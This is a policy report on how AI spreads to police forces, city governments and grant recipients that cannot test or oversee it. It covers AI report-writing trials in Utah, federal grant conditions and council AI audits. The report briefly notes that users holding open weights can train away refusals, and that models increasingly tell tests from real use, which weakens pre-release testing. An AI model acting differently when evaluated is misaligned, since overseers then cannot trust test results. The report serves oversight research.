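# How AI spreads to agencies, firms and states that cannot audit it

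## What it takes to oversee an AI system, and how the ability gets lost

A few companies and governments build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Thousands of smaller agencies, firms and states then acquire them through grants, purchases, subscriptions, resale, free downloads and export programmes. This spread is called diffusion. Many recipients cannot test the systems, detect their failures or make the seller fix them. The possible results range from an incorrect police report to, on some accounts, a catastrophe.

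### A police force on a free trial

In autumn 2025 the police department of Heber City, Utah, tested two programs that write police reports from body-camera recordings. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) gives the fullest account. Weekday officers used Draft One, from the police-technology company Axon, and weekend officers used Code Four, from a startup that two 19-year-old university dropouts had launched that year. Both trials were free and ran for two months. With Draft One, an officer selects a recording, gets a draft, edits it, signs a statement that it is accurate and pastes it into the department's database. Chief Parker Sever quoted a sergeant who had finished a report in eight minutes that would normally take an hour.

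The department knew little about the software it was trying. Draft One did not keep the original draft, so nobody could later compare the software's words with the officer's. Axon offers a setting that inserts absurd errors into every draft, and the officer has to find and delete them before filing. The setting was off in Heber City, and Sever said he had not known about it. Axon had announced that its own studies found no statistically significant racial differences in the drafts, and in April 2024 it promised a fuller report, which the newspaper could not find. Draft One would have cost about $30,000 a year, enough to need the city council's approval, while Code Four would have cost $6,000 to $8,000, which the chief could authorise alone. By December the department was leaning towards Code Four because it was cheaper and wrote more comprehensive reports.

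That month Code Four wrote that a Heber City officer had turned into a frog. According to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, the software had picked up the soundtrack of a Disney film playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) gave the story national coverage. The Park Record reports that Sever told the council nearly the same story in late October, but about the West Jordan police and a *Harry Potter* film. Either there were two incidents, or the details of one changed in the retelling.

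Anyone who reads a draft report will catch a frog in it, but an officer at the end of a shift is much less likely to notice that the software recorded a "yeah" meaning "I'm listening" as agreement. Sever expected supervisors and the records office to stop faulty reports. KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the force had added live translation during traffic stops and a tool that searches laws and policy manuals. Sever had read some of the AI reports and thought they were better than what officers had written before. He also said that every platform must comply with federal information security law, but that doesn't ensure that its translations are accurate.

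The force compared two products, made officers sign for their reports and had supervisors read them, but it still could not have told its council how often the software made mistakes.

### The words for it

A supplier is any developer, vendor, reseller, grant-maker or exporting state that passes AI on. A recipient is the agency, firm or state that receives the AI and uses it. One organisation can be both. Axon supplies Draft One to the police, but it also receives the underlying model from another company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that it runs on a variant of ChatGPT.

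An audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of how people use it, against stated criteria. Sever's reading of some reports was not an audit, because he had no stated criteria or fixed sample. Oversight capacity is a recipient's ability to know what AI it runs, test it, notice failures, and correct or stop it. The oversight gap is the difference between the checks a use of AI needs and the checks someone carries out. A recipient with no oversight capacity may still have a small gap if its supplier or a regulator does the checking. The gap can also be large despite excellent staff, if nobody asks them to check.

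### Five parts of oversight capacity

A recipient first has to know which systems are in use, and where. When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for their AI-written reports, the department said it could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, because its officers had to leave a disclosure at the foot of each report and a clerk could search for the words "Draft One". EFF also obtained emails in which a sergeant in Frederick, Colorado, said his force could find such reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after turning it off. Axon, the supplier, had been keeping its own list and sent Frederick a copy. The company has since built a usage report into the product, according to its *Draft One User Guide* (2026). This part of the problem has shrunk because Axon, which had the capacity to track the reports, changed its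 software.

Access to test means being able to obtain the system's inputs and outputs. For Draft One, the most important of these is the original draft, which Axon chose not to store. An Axon product manager explained at a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". California then passed SB 524, which requires police forces to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, according to the California State Senate's summary. Axon now offers a setting that retains drafts, but it is off by default. According to the guide, people assigned to a newly created user role can by default generate a draft from a transcript, but they cannot watch the underlying footage until someone grants them permission.

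Even with every draft on file, someone has to know how to test them for accuracy. That person would have to compare a sample of recordings with their drafts, count the errors, and check whether they are more common with strong accents, slang or several people talking at once. Reading the finished reports isn't enough, because an inaccurate report can read as fluently as an accurate one. Axon had people who could run such a study, but a department that can barely spare officers from patrol probably doesn't.

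Noticing failures in daily use is different from testing. Axon's planted errors (one example in the guide is a spy network of highly trained squirrels) show whether an officer has read the draft. Another optional setting also checks this by requiring changes to between 10 and 40 percent of the words, although moving words around counts as a change. Neither setting would reveal a plausible mistake that an attentive officer believed. The safeguards can also fail. Engineers found a bug that had let officers bypass them at least three times, and the Frederick police learned of it from Axon.

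Oversight also requires the power to correct or stop the system. The sheriff's office in Summit County, next door to Heber City, tested Draft One for 90 days with six deputies. It insisted on the planted errors, found that careful checking took up much of the time saved, and decided not to buy the software. Stopping was easy after a small, free trial, but it can be harder once equipment is in place. The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah city’s decision to scrap a Flock contract* (2026) reports that the council of Washington Terrace, another Utah suburb, cancelled an order for three more cameras from the surveillance company Flock. A month later, after a private meeting with the company, the council voted 4–1 to keep the three it already had. Correcting a system is rarer still, because a police force can change the settings a vendor gives it or stop using the product, but it cannot repair the model.

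### What each route takes away

How much of this ability a recipient keeps depends on how it gets the AI. Many recipients use a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The customer sees only the inputs and outputs. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced), so anyone can download, run and change the model. The difference matters most for safeguards, the measures that stop or detect harmful use. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in its weights, so a user who has the weights can remove it with further training. Filters, monitoring and account bans mostly run on the supplier's servers and don't come with a downloaded model.

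Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, divided these arrangements into seven levels, from fully closed models to fully open release, with two kinds of API and weights that anyone can download in between. She concluded that the risks of malicious use, breaking rules and taking humans out of decisions all rise with access. Her evidence was interviews, a survey and the judgment of a working group, so the ranking is informed opinion rather than measurement. She also gives an example of how little a supplier's vetting may do to control access. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights leaked online a week after it began taking requests.

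For a recipient that wants to check its AI, though, more access on Brammer's scale is also an advantage, because it lets the recipient test more. The table gives the usual effect of each route, but a good contract can restore some of what a route removes.

| Route | Knowing what is in use | Access to test | Skill to test | Noticing failures | Power to correct or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Mostly intact | Vendor decides | No budget | Weaker | Weaker |
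| Purchase | Blurred by bundles | Vendor decides | Not included | Vendor's logs | Contract terms |
| API | Model may change | Queries only | Not included | Outputs only | Can only leave |
| Resale | Often lost | Queries only | Not included | Often lost | Can only leave |
| Open weights | Intact | Full | Not included | No supplier watching | Own copy only |
| State export | Partial | By agreement | Often scarce | Supplier's engineers | Weak if dependent |

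Vendors often sell AI as an add-on to something the recipient already has. EFF notes that Axon is also the largest US provider of police body cameras, so a police department can add Draft One to an existing contract. An API supplier may update its model overnight. A reseller may provide a different model from the one the customer paid for, a practice known as model substitution. Open weights give the recipient complete control of its own copy, but nobody can recall the other copies. In the skill column, no route supplies the ability to test the product, so a recipient that lacks it has to hire or borrow people who have it.

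### Malicious, careless, and careful but unable to check

Discussions of AI spreading to weaker actors often conflate three kinds of recipient. The first wants to do harm, such as a group seeking help with a weapon. The second is careless and doesn't check the system even though it could. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, illustrated that temptation to the Park Record by describing an officer who has cut an hour's work to ten minutes and decides to get it down to thirty seconds. The third would like to check the system but can't, because it lacks the records, the access or the staff.

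This subject centres on careful recipients that cannot check an AI system, because governments and developers have familiar ways to deal with malicious and careless ones. They can deny malicious users access or build safeguards against them, and they can set duties for careless users and punish those who ignore them. But a duty to test does not help a police department that has no drafts to test and nobody who knows how to test them. Careful recipients with this problem are probably also the most common kind, although no one seems to have counted.

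Malice and carelessness still matter, because both are easier to get away with when nobody can check. If a police force doesn't keep the AI's drafts, its chief cannot tell an officer who corrected twelve mistakes from one who accepted the draft without checking it. EFF warns that an officer caught in a lie could blame the software, and nobody could prove otherwise. Malicious users also benefit when a model reaches an organisation that cannot see how people are using it, or when the model loses its safeguards along the way.

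### The argument in four premises

The concern about diffusion can take the form of an argument, each step of which could turn out to be false:

1. AI capability spreads faster than oversight capacity.
2. Suppliers do not pass their checks on with the capability.
3. Unchecked use causes harm that checking would have prevented.
4. Some of that harm could be catastrophic.

If all four premises hold, the spread of AI to recipients that cannot check it raises the risk of harm, including catastrophe. Premises 1 and 2 together produce a widening oversight gap, unless a regulator or other outsider does the checking. Without premise 3, the gap would be harmless. Premise 4 needs separate support, because even a large number of bad police reports would not amount to a catastrophe.

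To judge whether capability outruns oversight, one has to compare how fast each is spreading, and researchers have measured the spread of capability far better. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more and judged that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, though adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remained below 10 percent. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argued that governments had built their rules around a few visible developers with enormous data centres, while cheaper methods were letting many more people build capable models. It cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13. At the central figure, the requirement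 falls about 140-fold in five years. The open-weight lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed one, is another measure of how fast capability spreads. Measuring oversight capacity would require yearly counts of recipients that can list their AI systems, employ someone able to test them, or have ever switched one off. Local evidence of adoption is thinner. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found that a small but growing number of departments used such tools, but gave no rate of growth.

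A researcher could test whether checks get passed on by following one model down several distribution routes and recording which safeguards still work at the end of each. Draft One suggests the answer may be mixed. Axon ships it with drafting blocked for felonies and for any incident that led to an arrest, but a department can lift those blocks, and it has to switch on draft retention and the planted errors itself. Further up the supply chain, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such efforts are voluntary. The researcher would need to check whether anything in those frameworks still binds a reseller or a reseller's customer.

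Testing whether unchecked use leads to harm requires comparing similar recipients that use AI in similar ways but check it to different degrees. Incident counts alone can mislead badly. A police force that keeps its AI drafts and audits them will find more errors than one that does neither, so it will look worse even though its oversight is better. Counts based on news reports are also skewed, because the errors that reach the news are the funny ones.

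Evidence about catastrophic risk has to be indirect, because it is needed before a catastrophe happens. Useful evidence would include tests of whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, and of whether its safeguards still work once the recipient has it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help to novices. They also report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Even the world's best-equipped developers face this problem, and recipients further down the chain have far fewer resources for testing.

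## Government grants that pay for AI

Heber City's police needed the city council's approval to buy Draft One. A grant can weaken that check, because local politicians tend to look less closely at equipment that someone else pays for. Free trials and donated equipment can have a similar effect. A grant, unlike these, comes from an agency that could ask whether the AI works before paying for it, but US federal agencies rarely do.

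### From statute to purchase

In a discretionary grant, the agency chooses who gets the money. At least 38 federal bodies make such grants, which came to more than $239.5 billion in 2024, according to Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO*. A typical grant goes through six steps:

1. Congress passes a statute that lets the agency make grants and determines how much discretion it has. A rule on AI at this stage would bind everyone further down.
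2. The agency publishes a funding notice (a notice of funding opportunity, or NOFO). It describes the programme, who may apply, how the agency will judge applications and what the money may not buy. Here the agency could refuse to pay for face recognition, or require every recipient to test its software.
3. Reviewers judge the applications, often with a points system. They can reward a good testing plan if the notice made that one of the criteria.
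4. The agency makes the award and sets its terms, which can include monitoring, technical help and special conditions for recipients with a poor record. Under a cooperative agreement, a close relative of the grant, the agency also stays involved in the work.
5. The recipient buys the AI from a vendor. Any right to test the system or see its records now depends on a contract between those two.
6. The recipient reports back, and the agency may visit. Agencies mostly look for fraud at this stage. They can recover money from a recipient that strays from the programme's goals, but they rarely do.

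The second step matters most, because agencies can rarely add new rules once funding has begun. The recipient accepted the award on the terms it saw, and by the time a problem comes to light, it may have spent the money and signed a multi-year contract. The agency therefore has to foresee a misuse before anyone has applied. If it fails to, it can add a rule to the next notice, but that rule will apply only to the next round of recipients.

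Agencies sometimes show this kind of foresight with other technologies. In 2018 the National Institute of Standards and Technology offered money for indoor maps made with lasers, and told applicants in its notice to explain how they would use the lasers safely and warn people in the building. The scoring section did not mention lasers but gave points for understanding the programme's goals, so applicants had to work out whether laser safety counted. Bateyko and Levy found that many notices scatter their requirements like this, which makes it hard for applicants to know what they must do and for agencies to keep track of what they have asked for.

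### What 40,514 funding notices asked about AI

To find out how often agencies set conditions on AI, Bateyko and Levy downloaded funding notices from Grants.gov, the government's central website for grants. They matched 40,514 complete notices from 2009 to 2024 to the site's records. They then searched for 13 terms from the White House budget office's definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model". The search found 633 notices, and 407 remained after they read them and discarded irrelevant matches, such as a phrase in a standard appendix.

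They sorted the 407 by what each notice did:

| What the notice did | Number of notices |
|---|---|
| Paid for research on AI or its applications | 124 |
| Suggested AI as a tool for some other goal | 109 |
| Paid for education or careers in AI | 108 |
| Paid for an AI tool as a main result | 60 |
| Encouraged partnerships with AI businesses | 6 |

The 109 suggestions are the most relevant to recipients that cannot check the AI they use. In these programmes AI is only a means to another end, so the agency is less likely to have thought about how it could fail. The Centers for Disease Control suggested using machine learning to identify spina bifida, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed using it to identify tenants at risk of eviction.

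Only nine of the 407 programmes, about 2 percent, had criteria or conditions specific to AI. Some required disclosure. A 2024 Department of Energy programme asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the staff responsible, and a health department programme asked them to show that they knew the federal principles for safe AI. Others discouraged or banned AI. The Library of Congress stopped recipients from using generative AI to produce teaching materials, though it allowed spellchecking, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" for treating water pollution. One State Department programme turned away AI projects partly because it had no expert who could evaluate them.

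Among the study's examples, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, came closest to requiring an audit. In 2018 it required developers of tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes so that a third party could audit them. The institute was also behind a 2016 programme to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend. Bateyko and Levy put 25 of the 407 notices in contexts like this one, where federal policy on agencies' own AI would presume a need for extra oversight. They add that a notice doesn't contain enough detail to show whether a particular use would qualify.

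The study has several limits. Agencies don't have to upload the full text of their notices to Grants.gov, and two of the largest research funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, are missing. Bateyko and Levy left out defence and intelligence agencies, which have their own guidelines. They also counted a general rule, such as one on data management, only if the agency said it applied to AI, so nine is an undercount of the rules that might restrain an AI system in practice.

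The keywords are probably a bigger problem for anyone interested in policing. They include neither "facial recognition" nor "license plate reader", so the search would have missed any notice that offered money for either without using a more general term. The study therefore likely leaves out some grants whose recipients think they are buying a camera rather than AI. The missing notices probably wouldn't reverse the main finding, because an agency that doesn't describe a product as AI is unlikely to have set AI-specific conditions on it.

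The government is a supplier of AI, but it doesn't have a list of the AI it pays for. Outsiders can't compile one from spending records either. Bateyko and Levy compared the full grant notices with the summaries on Grants.gov and the government's spending database, and found that both left out mentions of AI.

### The federal AI rules exempt grants

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has rules for AI, but they cover federal agencies' own use. Its 2024 memo M-24-10, which put President Biden's executive order on AI into practice, required agencies to manage the risks of AI that could affect people's rights or safety, but expressly exempted grants. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which kept most of the list of sensitive uses. Bateyko and Levy report that the new memo does not apply to grant programmes either.

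Suppose a federal law enforcement agency buys software to identify suspects. If the use counts as "high-impact" under M-25-21, the agency must assess its likely effects, test the software before deployment, monitor it afterwards and consult the people it affects. If the agency instead gives a city money to buy the same software, the memo doesn't require anyone to take these steps. The city is probably less able to test the software than the agency is, so the exemption removes the checks where they would be most useful.

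OMB appears to have excluded grants knowingly. Advocacy groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had urged it to cover them when the first memo was a draft. (Bateyko co-wrote one of these submissions, for the Center for Democracy & Technology.) The Biden administration's biosecurity policy, which came from the same executive order, did apply its controls to grant money. OMB told grant-makers they could adopt the AI practices voluntarily, but Bateyko and Levy found only two passing mentions of grants in 22 agencies' plans for complying with the memo. They found one agency, the National Institute of Justice, that seems to have taken up the suggestion. In January 2025 it asked researchers who wanted to study AI in criminal justice to identify risks to safety and rights.

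That was the position in mid-2025, and little seems to have changed since. The best evidence is the Justice Department's Model Cities Initiative, a large grant programme from June 2026. Grants can be used for AI systems under its funding notice, which does not apply the OMB practices or any others specific to AI.

### Cameras in public housing

HUD gave public housing authorities money to reduce crime, and some of them spent it on security cameras. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that officials were using the cameras to watch tenants. Some used face recognition to track them, and some searched the footage for lease violations that would justify an eviction. Members of Congress demanded that HUD step in. According to Bateyko and Levy, HUD replied that the authorities had broken no rules, since the grant had not banned face recognition or other uses of the cameras. HUD then banned automated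 surveillance in future grants.

The housing authorities may have been able to check their AI, and some seem to have known exactly what they were doing with it. HUD, which made the grants, was at fault because it paid for cameras without considering what software they might run. Once it considered this, it wrote a ban into its grant conditions fairly quickly, but the ban did not cover the cameras it had already paid for.

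Rules set in advance do not help much if nobody enforces them. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that draws on Bateyko and Levy's study, describes a dispute over Justice Department grants for predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The grants required recipients to obey civil rights law. Senators called for a pause after finding that the department had failed to check whether the recipients' use of AI complied.

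### Plate readers in San Luis Obispo County

Operation Stonegarden is a Department of Homeland Security programme that pays local police to work with the Border Patrol. Some of the money buys automatic licence plate readers, which are cameras with software that recognises the plates of passing cars and records their location. In *How Border Patrol Is Helping Local Cops Expand Surveillance in California*, Sabino (2026) used purchasing records to trace how this happened in San Luis Obispo County, on California's central coast.

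In early 2019 privacy advocates discovered that the county sheriff's office, which then had one license plate camera, had given federal immigration officials access to its plate data. Later that year Sheriff Ian Parkinson used Stonegarden grant money to add Motorola plate readers. In 2025 he allocated another $45,000 in Stonegarden money to plate readers, and a few weeks later his department set up a network of 23 Flock cameras. The Flock cameras cost the county $69,000 a year, or $3,000 each.

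The timing suggests that the federal money helped pay for Flock, but a spokesperson for the sheriff denied this and told Sabino that the $45,000 would go to more Motorola readers. Sabino does not present a receipt that would settle the matter. Even if the sheriff's account is right, the grant paid for more surveillance, and the county's elected board approved it without discussing the technology.

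Bruce Gibson, a member of that board, told Sabino that the Stonegarden money came up as part of the annual budget. Nobody discussed the cameras. Gibson said the board usually lets the sheriff choose contractors, especially when the money doesn't come from the county's general funds. He said the possibility of serious policy issues "didn't enter my consciousness" until the misuse of Flock cameras elsewhere became more obvious. A board with no technical staff could still have asked who would have access to the data, particularly after the complaints of 2019. Part of the oversight gap therefore came from inattention, which the grant made easier.

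This seems to happen in more than one county. Sabino found that many California police agencies had bought plate readers with Stonegarden money, despite state laws that restrict cooperation with immigration enforcement. An older study of federal police grants by the law professor Catherine Crump, cited by Bateyko and Levy, found that the government encouraged police to buy surveillance equipment but gave them no guidance on how to use it. Local officials were unsure who was responsible for oversight and failed to write full plans for managing the data.

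Reporting under Stonegarden doesn't do much for local oversight either. The San Diego broadcaster KPBS (2026) found that Homeland Security and its private and international partners can use a database connected with the programme, but the public cannot. KPBS had to file a public records request to get reports from the sheriff in Riverside County. Most Stonegarden traffic stops there in 2023 and 2024 had led to no arrest, citation or drug seizure, and the recorded result was often "intel development". A county board would want to know this before renewing a grant.

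Recipients can refuse the money if someone raises the issue. UC San Diego's campus police had been taking it to help the Border Patrol, but the university left the programme after students protested, Huss (2026) reported in *UC San Diego is cutting ties with the Border Patrol*. A month later, *OC Cities Increasingly Embracing Homeland Security Grants For Cooperation With Border Patrol* (Elattar, Leon and Contreras, 2026) described Newport Beach and Orange as the latest Orange County cities to accept Homeland Security grants.

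### The Model Cities Initiative

In June 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) invited local governments serving at least 100,000 people to compete for about $300 million, which it planned to divide among two to four winners over three years. The funding notice encourages cities to adopt new technologies, "including drones and artificial intelligence". Allowable costs include AI systems, licence plate readers and real-time crime centres, where police bring together live data from across a city. The money can also pay for police salaries, victim services, mental health treatment and help for people leaving prison.

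Applicants had to accept a long list of conditions. The mayor or another senior official had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the city would comply with 8 U.S.C. § 1373, which bars local governments from preventing their staff from sharing people's immigration status with federal authorities. Recipients cannot spend the money on any programme that hinders immigration enforcement, for example by denying Homeland Security agents access. They may also have to reimburse the federal government if it sends officers to deal with a surge in crime. They must promise to work closely with the department and, "as appropriate", to take direction from it.

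The department also keeps considerable power after the award. It chose cooperative agreements, and it must approve each city's partners, detailed plan and final budget. It releases the money as the city completes milestones. This largely avoids the usual difficulty of controlling a grant once the recipient has it.

The notice sets no conditions specific to AI. A city doesn't have to test an AI system, record its errors or name someone who can switch it off, and the budget form has a single line for technology. Applicants asked whether there was any limit on what they could buy for a real-time crime centre. In its published answers, the Department of Justice (2026) said they could expand such a centre and lease or renovate space for it, but mentioned no limit on the technology. Elsewhere in the same document, it discouraged stand-alone equipment purchases.

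The department could still ask for more when it approves the plans. It might make an accuracy test one of the milestones, so that a city received the rest of its money only after showing that the software worked on local data. Cities could also build some oversight capacity on their own, since the notice lets them hire data analysts and pay for training, although the training subjects it suggests do not include evaluating AI.

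*Trump Administration Hijacks Police Grants to Leverage Local Police* (Stanley 2026), written for the ACLU, attacks the initiative as an attempt to use money as bait and turn local police into instruments of the federal government. The official notice confirms Stanley's facts about the immigration conditions and the technology. It gives less support to his description of the programme as heavily weighted towards surveillance, because technology is only one of eight spending categories and the notice doesn't set shares for them. Stanley acknowledges that some of the money could go to mental health services and alternatives to prison, and he objects mostly to the conditions the department attached. The conditions it did not attach also matter for a city that cannot audit its AI.

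The conditions may also affect which cities get AI. According to Biometric Update's *US DoJ ‘Model Cities’ initiative links policing technology to federal enforcement priorities*, places that limit police surveillance or cooperation with immigration enforcement could be at a disadvantage. If so, the money would tend to go to cities with fewer local checks on the technology it buys. This effect is plausible but unmeasured, and testing it would require comparing the surveillance rules of cities that won grants, cities that applied and lost, and cities that didn't apply.

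Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*, reported in September that New Orleans was the latest city to refuse the Justice Department's Model Cities programme. On 4 November the department announced awards of nearly $300 million to four jurisdictions, according to Roebuck (2026), in *DOJ announces nearly $300M for hiring, technology and crime reduction*. One of them, Jackson, Mississippi, received more than $63 million. Nearly 50 cities had competed, according to WXXV's *Department of Justice names Jackson model cities winner* (2026). Outside this programme, the department was offering more than a billion dollars on the condition that recipients cooperate with immigration enforcement, as Anderson (2026) found in *The DOJ is doling out local police grants*.

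### The case for light conditions

Every grant condition takes time and money to meet, and the burden is heaviest for small applicants. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on transport grants, which Bateyko and Levy cite, said that certifying compliance can delay applicants or keep them out. If an independent test of a plate reader's accuracy cost $20,000, it would take 44 percent of San Luis Obispo's $45,000 but only about 0.03 percent of Jackson's award. A rule that is trivial for a large city could lead a rural sheriff not to apply, or to spend the money on a consultant to fill in the form.

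Many uses of AI don't warrant extra scrutiny. A grant recipient using it to tidy a spreadsheet poses little danger, and a duty to disclose every such use would soon cover nearly every grant. The Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges this and proposes asking for more detail only where a high-risk use is foreseeable. Bateyko and Levy counted 25 notices in sensitive contexts, about 6 percent of those that mentioned AI. Extra scrutiny for those notices seems a modest burden, though it would grow if agencies also had to look for AI inside ordinary equipment such as cameras.

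Fully testing each AI system before awarding grants would also delay them. The Model Cities Initiative went from an invitation to a list of winners in five months, and full trials would have taken longer. A city with a high murder rate has good reason to object to the delay. But it could hire officers at once and wait for test results before using the AI, so urgency is more a reason to test later than to skip testing.

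The argument from local autonomy is harder to answer. Critics of grant conditions object that agencies overstep when they impose requirements Congress never wrote into law. *What Local Leaders Should Know About DOJ's New Model Cities Initiative* (Ors, 2026), an early guide for the National League of Cities, describes significant opportunities but also raises questions about federal involvement. An administration that can make a city test its AI can also make it share data or adopt a particular system, so a mayor who distrusts Washington might reasonably prefer no federal conditions on AI at all. But the content of a condition matters. A requirement to give the city council a list of the AI systems and their test results would leave the decision with the council and make it better informed.

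Someone would also have to enforce the rules. Bateyko and Levy cite research on policing grants showing that officials already struggle to oversee so many recipients, and the State Department programme that lacked an AI expert is unlikely to be the only one. Some proposals would have grants pay for recipients' oversight capacity, which would help with part of this problem. Without such money, the most realistic condition is probably just that recipients tell the agency and the public which AI systems they bought with the grant. Illinois legislators proposed AI disclosures for state grants in 2024. A list wouldn't show whether a plate reader was accurate, but with one, Gibson and his colleagues would at least have known that there was something to discuss.

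## AI bought by, or given to, local public agencies

A city that spends its own money on AI has to follow its own purchasing rules, which could provide some of the scrutiny that grants weaken. But most of those rules are decades old and treat AI the same way as school buses and pencils. They scrutinize purchases mainly according to price, which is a poor measure of AI's risks, because even a free program can write a false police report or leak what was said in a confidential meeting.

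### How AI reaches a city department

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of whom worked in technology departments, about how their cities buy AI. The employees said that in a competitive tender, the city describes what it wants, vendors submit proposals, a committee scores them, and the city negotiates a contract with a vendor. Some cities then need their council to approve the contract. At each step, someone can ask how well the AI works.

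Johnson and colleagues judged from the interviews that cities get most of their AI in other ways, but they did not count purchases. The table shows what each of these ways tends to skip.

| Way in | What happens | What it tends to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive tender | Vendors bid and staff score them | Nothing, if someone asks about AI |
| Small purchase | An employee pays with a city card | Tender, negotiation, often IT review |
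| Another government's contract | The city adopts terms someone else agreed | Tender, usually negotiation |
| Add-on or update | The vendor adds AI to a product in use | Usually every step |
| Free trial | The vendor lends the product | Tender, often the council |
| Donation | A company, foundation or rich resident pays | Tender, sometimes the council |

Purchases below a price limit, which varies by city, don't go through review, and the employee just accepts the vendor's standard terms. Adrian, the study's pseudonym for one city's IT director, said the city could do little to control or even see departments' purchases below a limit in the tens of thousands of dollars. Many AI subscriptions cost far less than that, and one city's trial of generative AI cost $5. In Adrian's city, an employee had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor.

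A city can close these gaps. One of the seven cities sent every arrangement with a company, including gifts, through a central review. Three had set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, that could also cover free tools. Such a review depends on employees reporting the AI they use, unless the city makes every purchase go through a single system. One city did this, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came in.

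### What city staff could ask of vendors

In many cities, the IT department's review was the only check on AI. Some cities made this review compulsory, while others treated it as advice and let the police and schools decide for themselves. IT reviewers traditionally look at security, ease of use and whether the product works with the city's other software. They tend to assume that software does what its makers programmed it to do. An AI system can pass all these checks and still give wrong answers. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it might make things up.

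Asking vendors better questions helped only partly. A privacy specialist said her department asked for accuracy figures but didn't know which figures were good enough. Vendors also tested their products on their own data, so a city couldn't compare one vendor's results with another's.

City employees asked vendors for error rates by demographic group, or whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data. Many vendors refused to answer, often saying the information was proprietary. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use the product, so they learned of its faults only afterwards. A free trial avoids this problem, and the Summit County sheriff's office used its trial of Draft One to decide against buying it. Trials often skip the formal review, but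 they can improve oversight if the recipient has a plan for testing the product.

Cities had more leverage when their AI reviewers could reject a purchase. In one city with a compulsory AI review, an IT director turned down a vendor that wouldn't disclose how well its model performed. Reviewers elsewhere lacked this power, and purchases often went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards. Cities found it hardest to refuse AI that vendors had added to products already in use. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but six employees described struggling to turn off AI features in software their cities depended on. Some vendors were more helpful. A drone company told one city where its system was inaccurate, and the city changed its policy to avoid using it there.

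Few cities seem to have tested their AI after buying it. Four of the employees described doing so, while seven thought monitoring was the vendor's job. One city had to invent its own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor provided neither results nor advice on how to get them. Johnson and colleagues think cities should do most of the testing themselves, since a vendor has little reason to publicise poor results. That is sensible for a city with analysts, but five of the seven cities could not develop their own AI, and the sample leaned towards large cities. A small town is likely to have fewer people who could do the testing.

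### Councils in England

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, had found similar problems in England a little earlier. For *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), it interviewed 29 experts at 19 organisations, including vendors, regulators and people with experience of local government, and held a workshop with 17 participants. Councils lacked people who could evaluate AI, so they left vendors to "mark their own homework". Some vendors avoided the official purchasing channels and sold directly to councils. Some exaggerated how widely and successfully other councils used their products. Councils rarely shared their results, so buyers had no easy way to check these claims.

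Central government maintains lists of approved suppliers, known as frameworks, but buyers and suppliers said it was unclear whether or how anyone had vetted the products on them. The listed supplier was not always the developer, which made it harder to establish who was responsible for a fault. Councils also had no clear way to get compensation if a product failed.

More guidance may not be enough. The institute had already reviewed 16 guidance documents and laws for public buyers and found more than 50 terms for social benefit and related ideas. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, has since offered buyers practical questions in *Responsibly buying AI*, but it acknowledges that staff need more support to question vendors properly. The questions should help a council that doesn't know where to start, but they won't help much with the American privacy specialist's problem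 of judging the answers.

### Large and small governments in New South Wales

Interviews can explain how oversight fails but not how often. The Audit Office of New South Wales, Australia, has come closer to measuring the frequency by putting similar questions to small councils and large state agencies. Its *Local government 2025*, published in January 2026, covers 90 councils that said they used AI. Its *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers ten state agencies with heavy or promising uses of AI.

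| What the auditor looked for | 90 councils | 10 state agencies |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all AI in use | 10% | 6 |
| An AI policy | 40% | 5 |
| Clear accountability for AI | 46% | 10 |
| AI staff training | 41% | 8 |
| AI risks in risk management | 12% | 5 |
| AI risks in IT procedures, including testing | 10% | 4 |
| Reporting on AI to senior managers | 10% (any) | 7 (regular) |
| AI risks in purchasing | 3% | 1 |

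The agencies did better on every row, and they had more AI to keep track of. iTnews' *NSW auditor* reports that an earlier review by the same office found 357 AI tools at 21 of the state's 26 largest agencies. The 90 councils reported only 109. The councils' figure is probably too low, because fewer than half of them monitor how many AI tools they have, and AI often comes in software they buy or in updates to software they already own. The auditor notes that many councils have only a few tools, so the lack of an inventory may matter less now than it will later.

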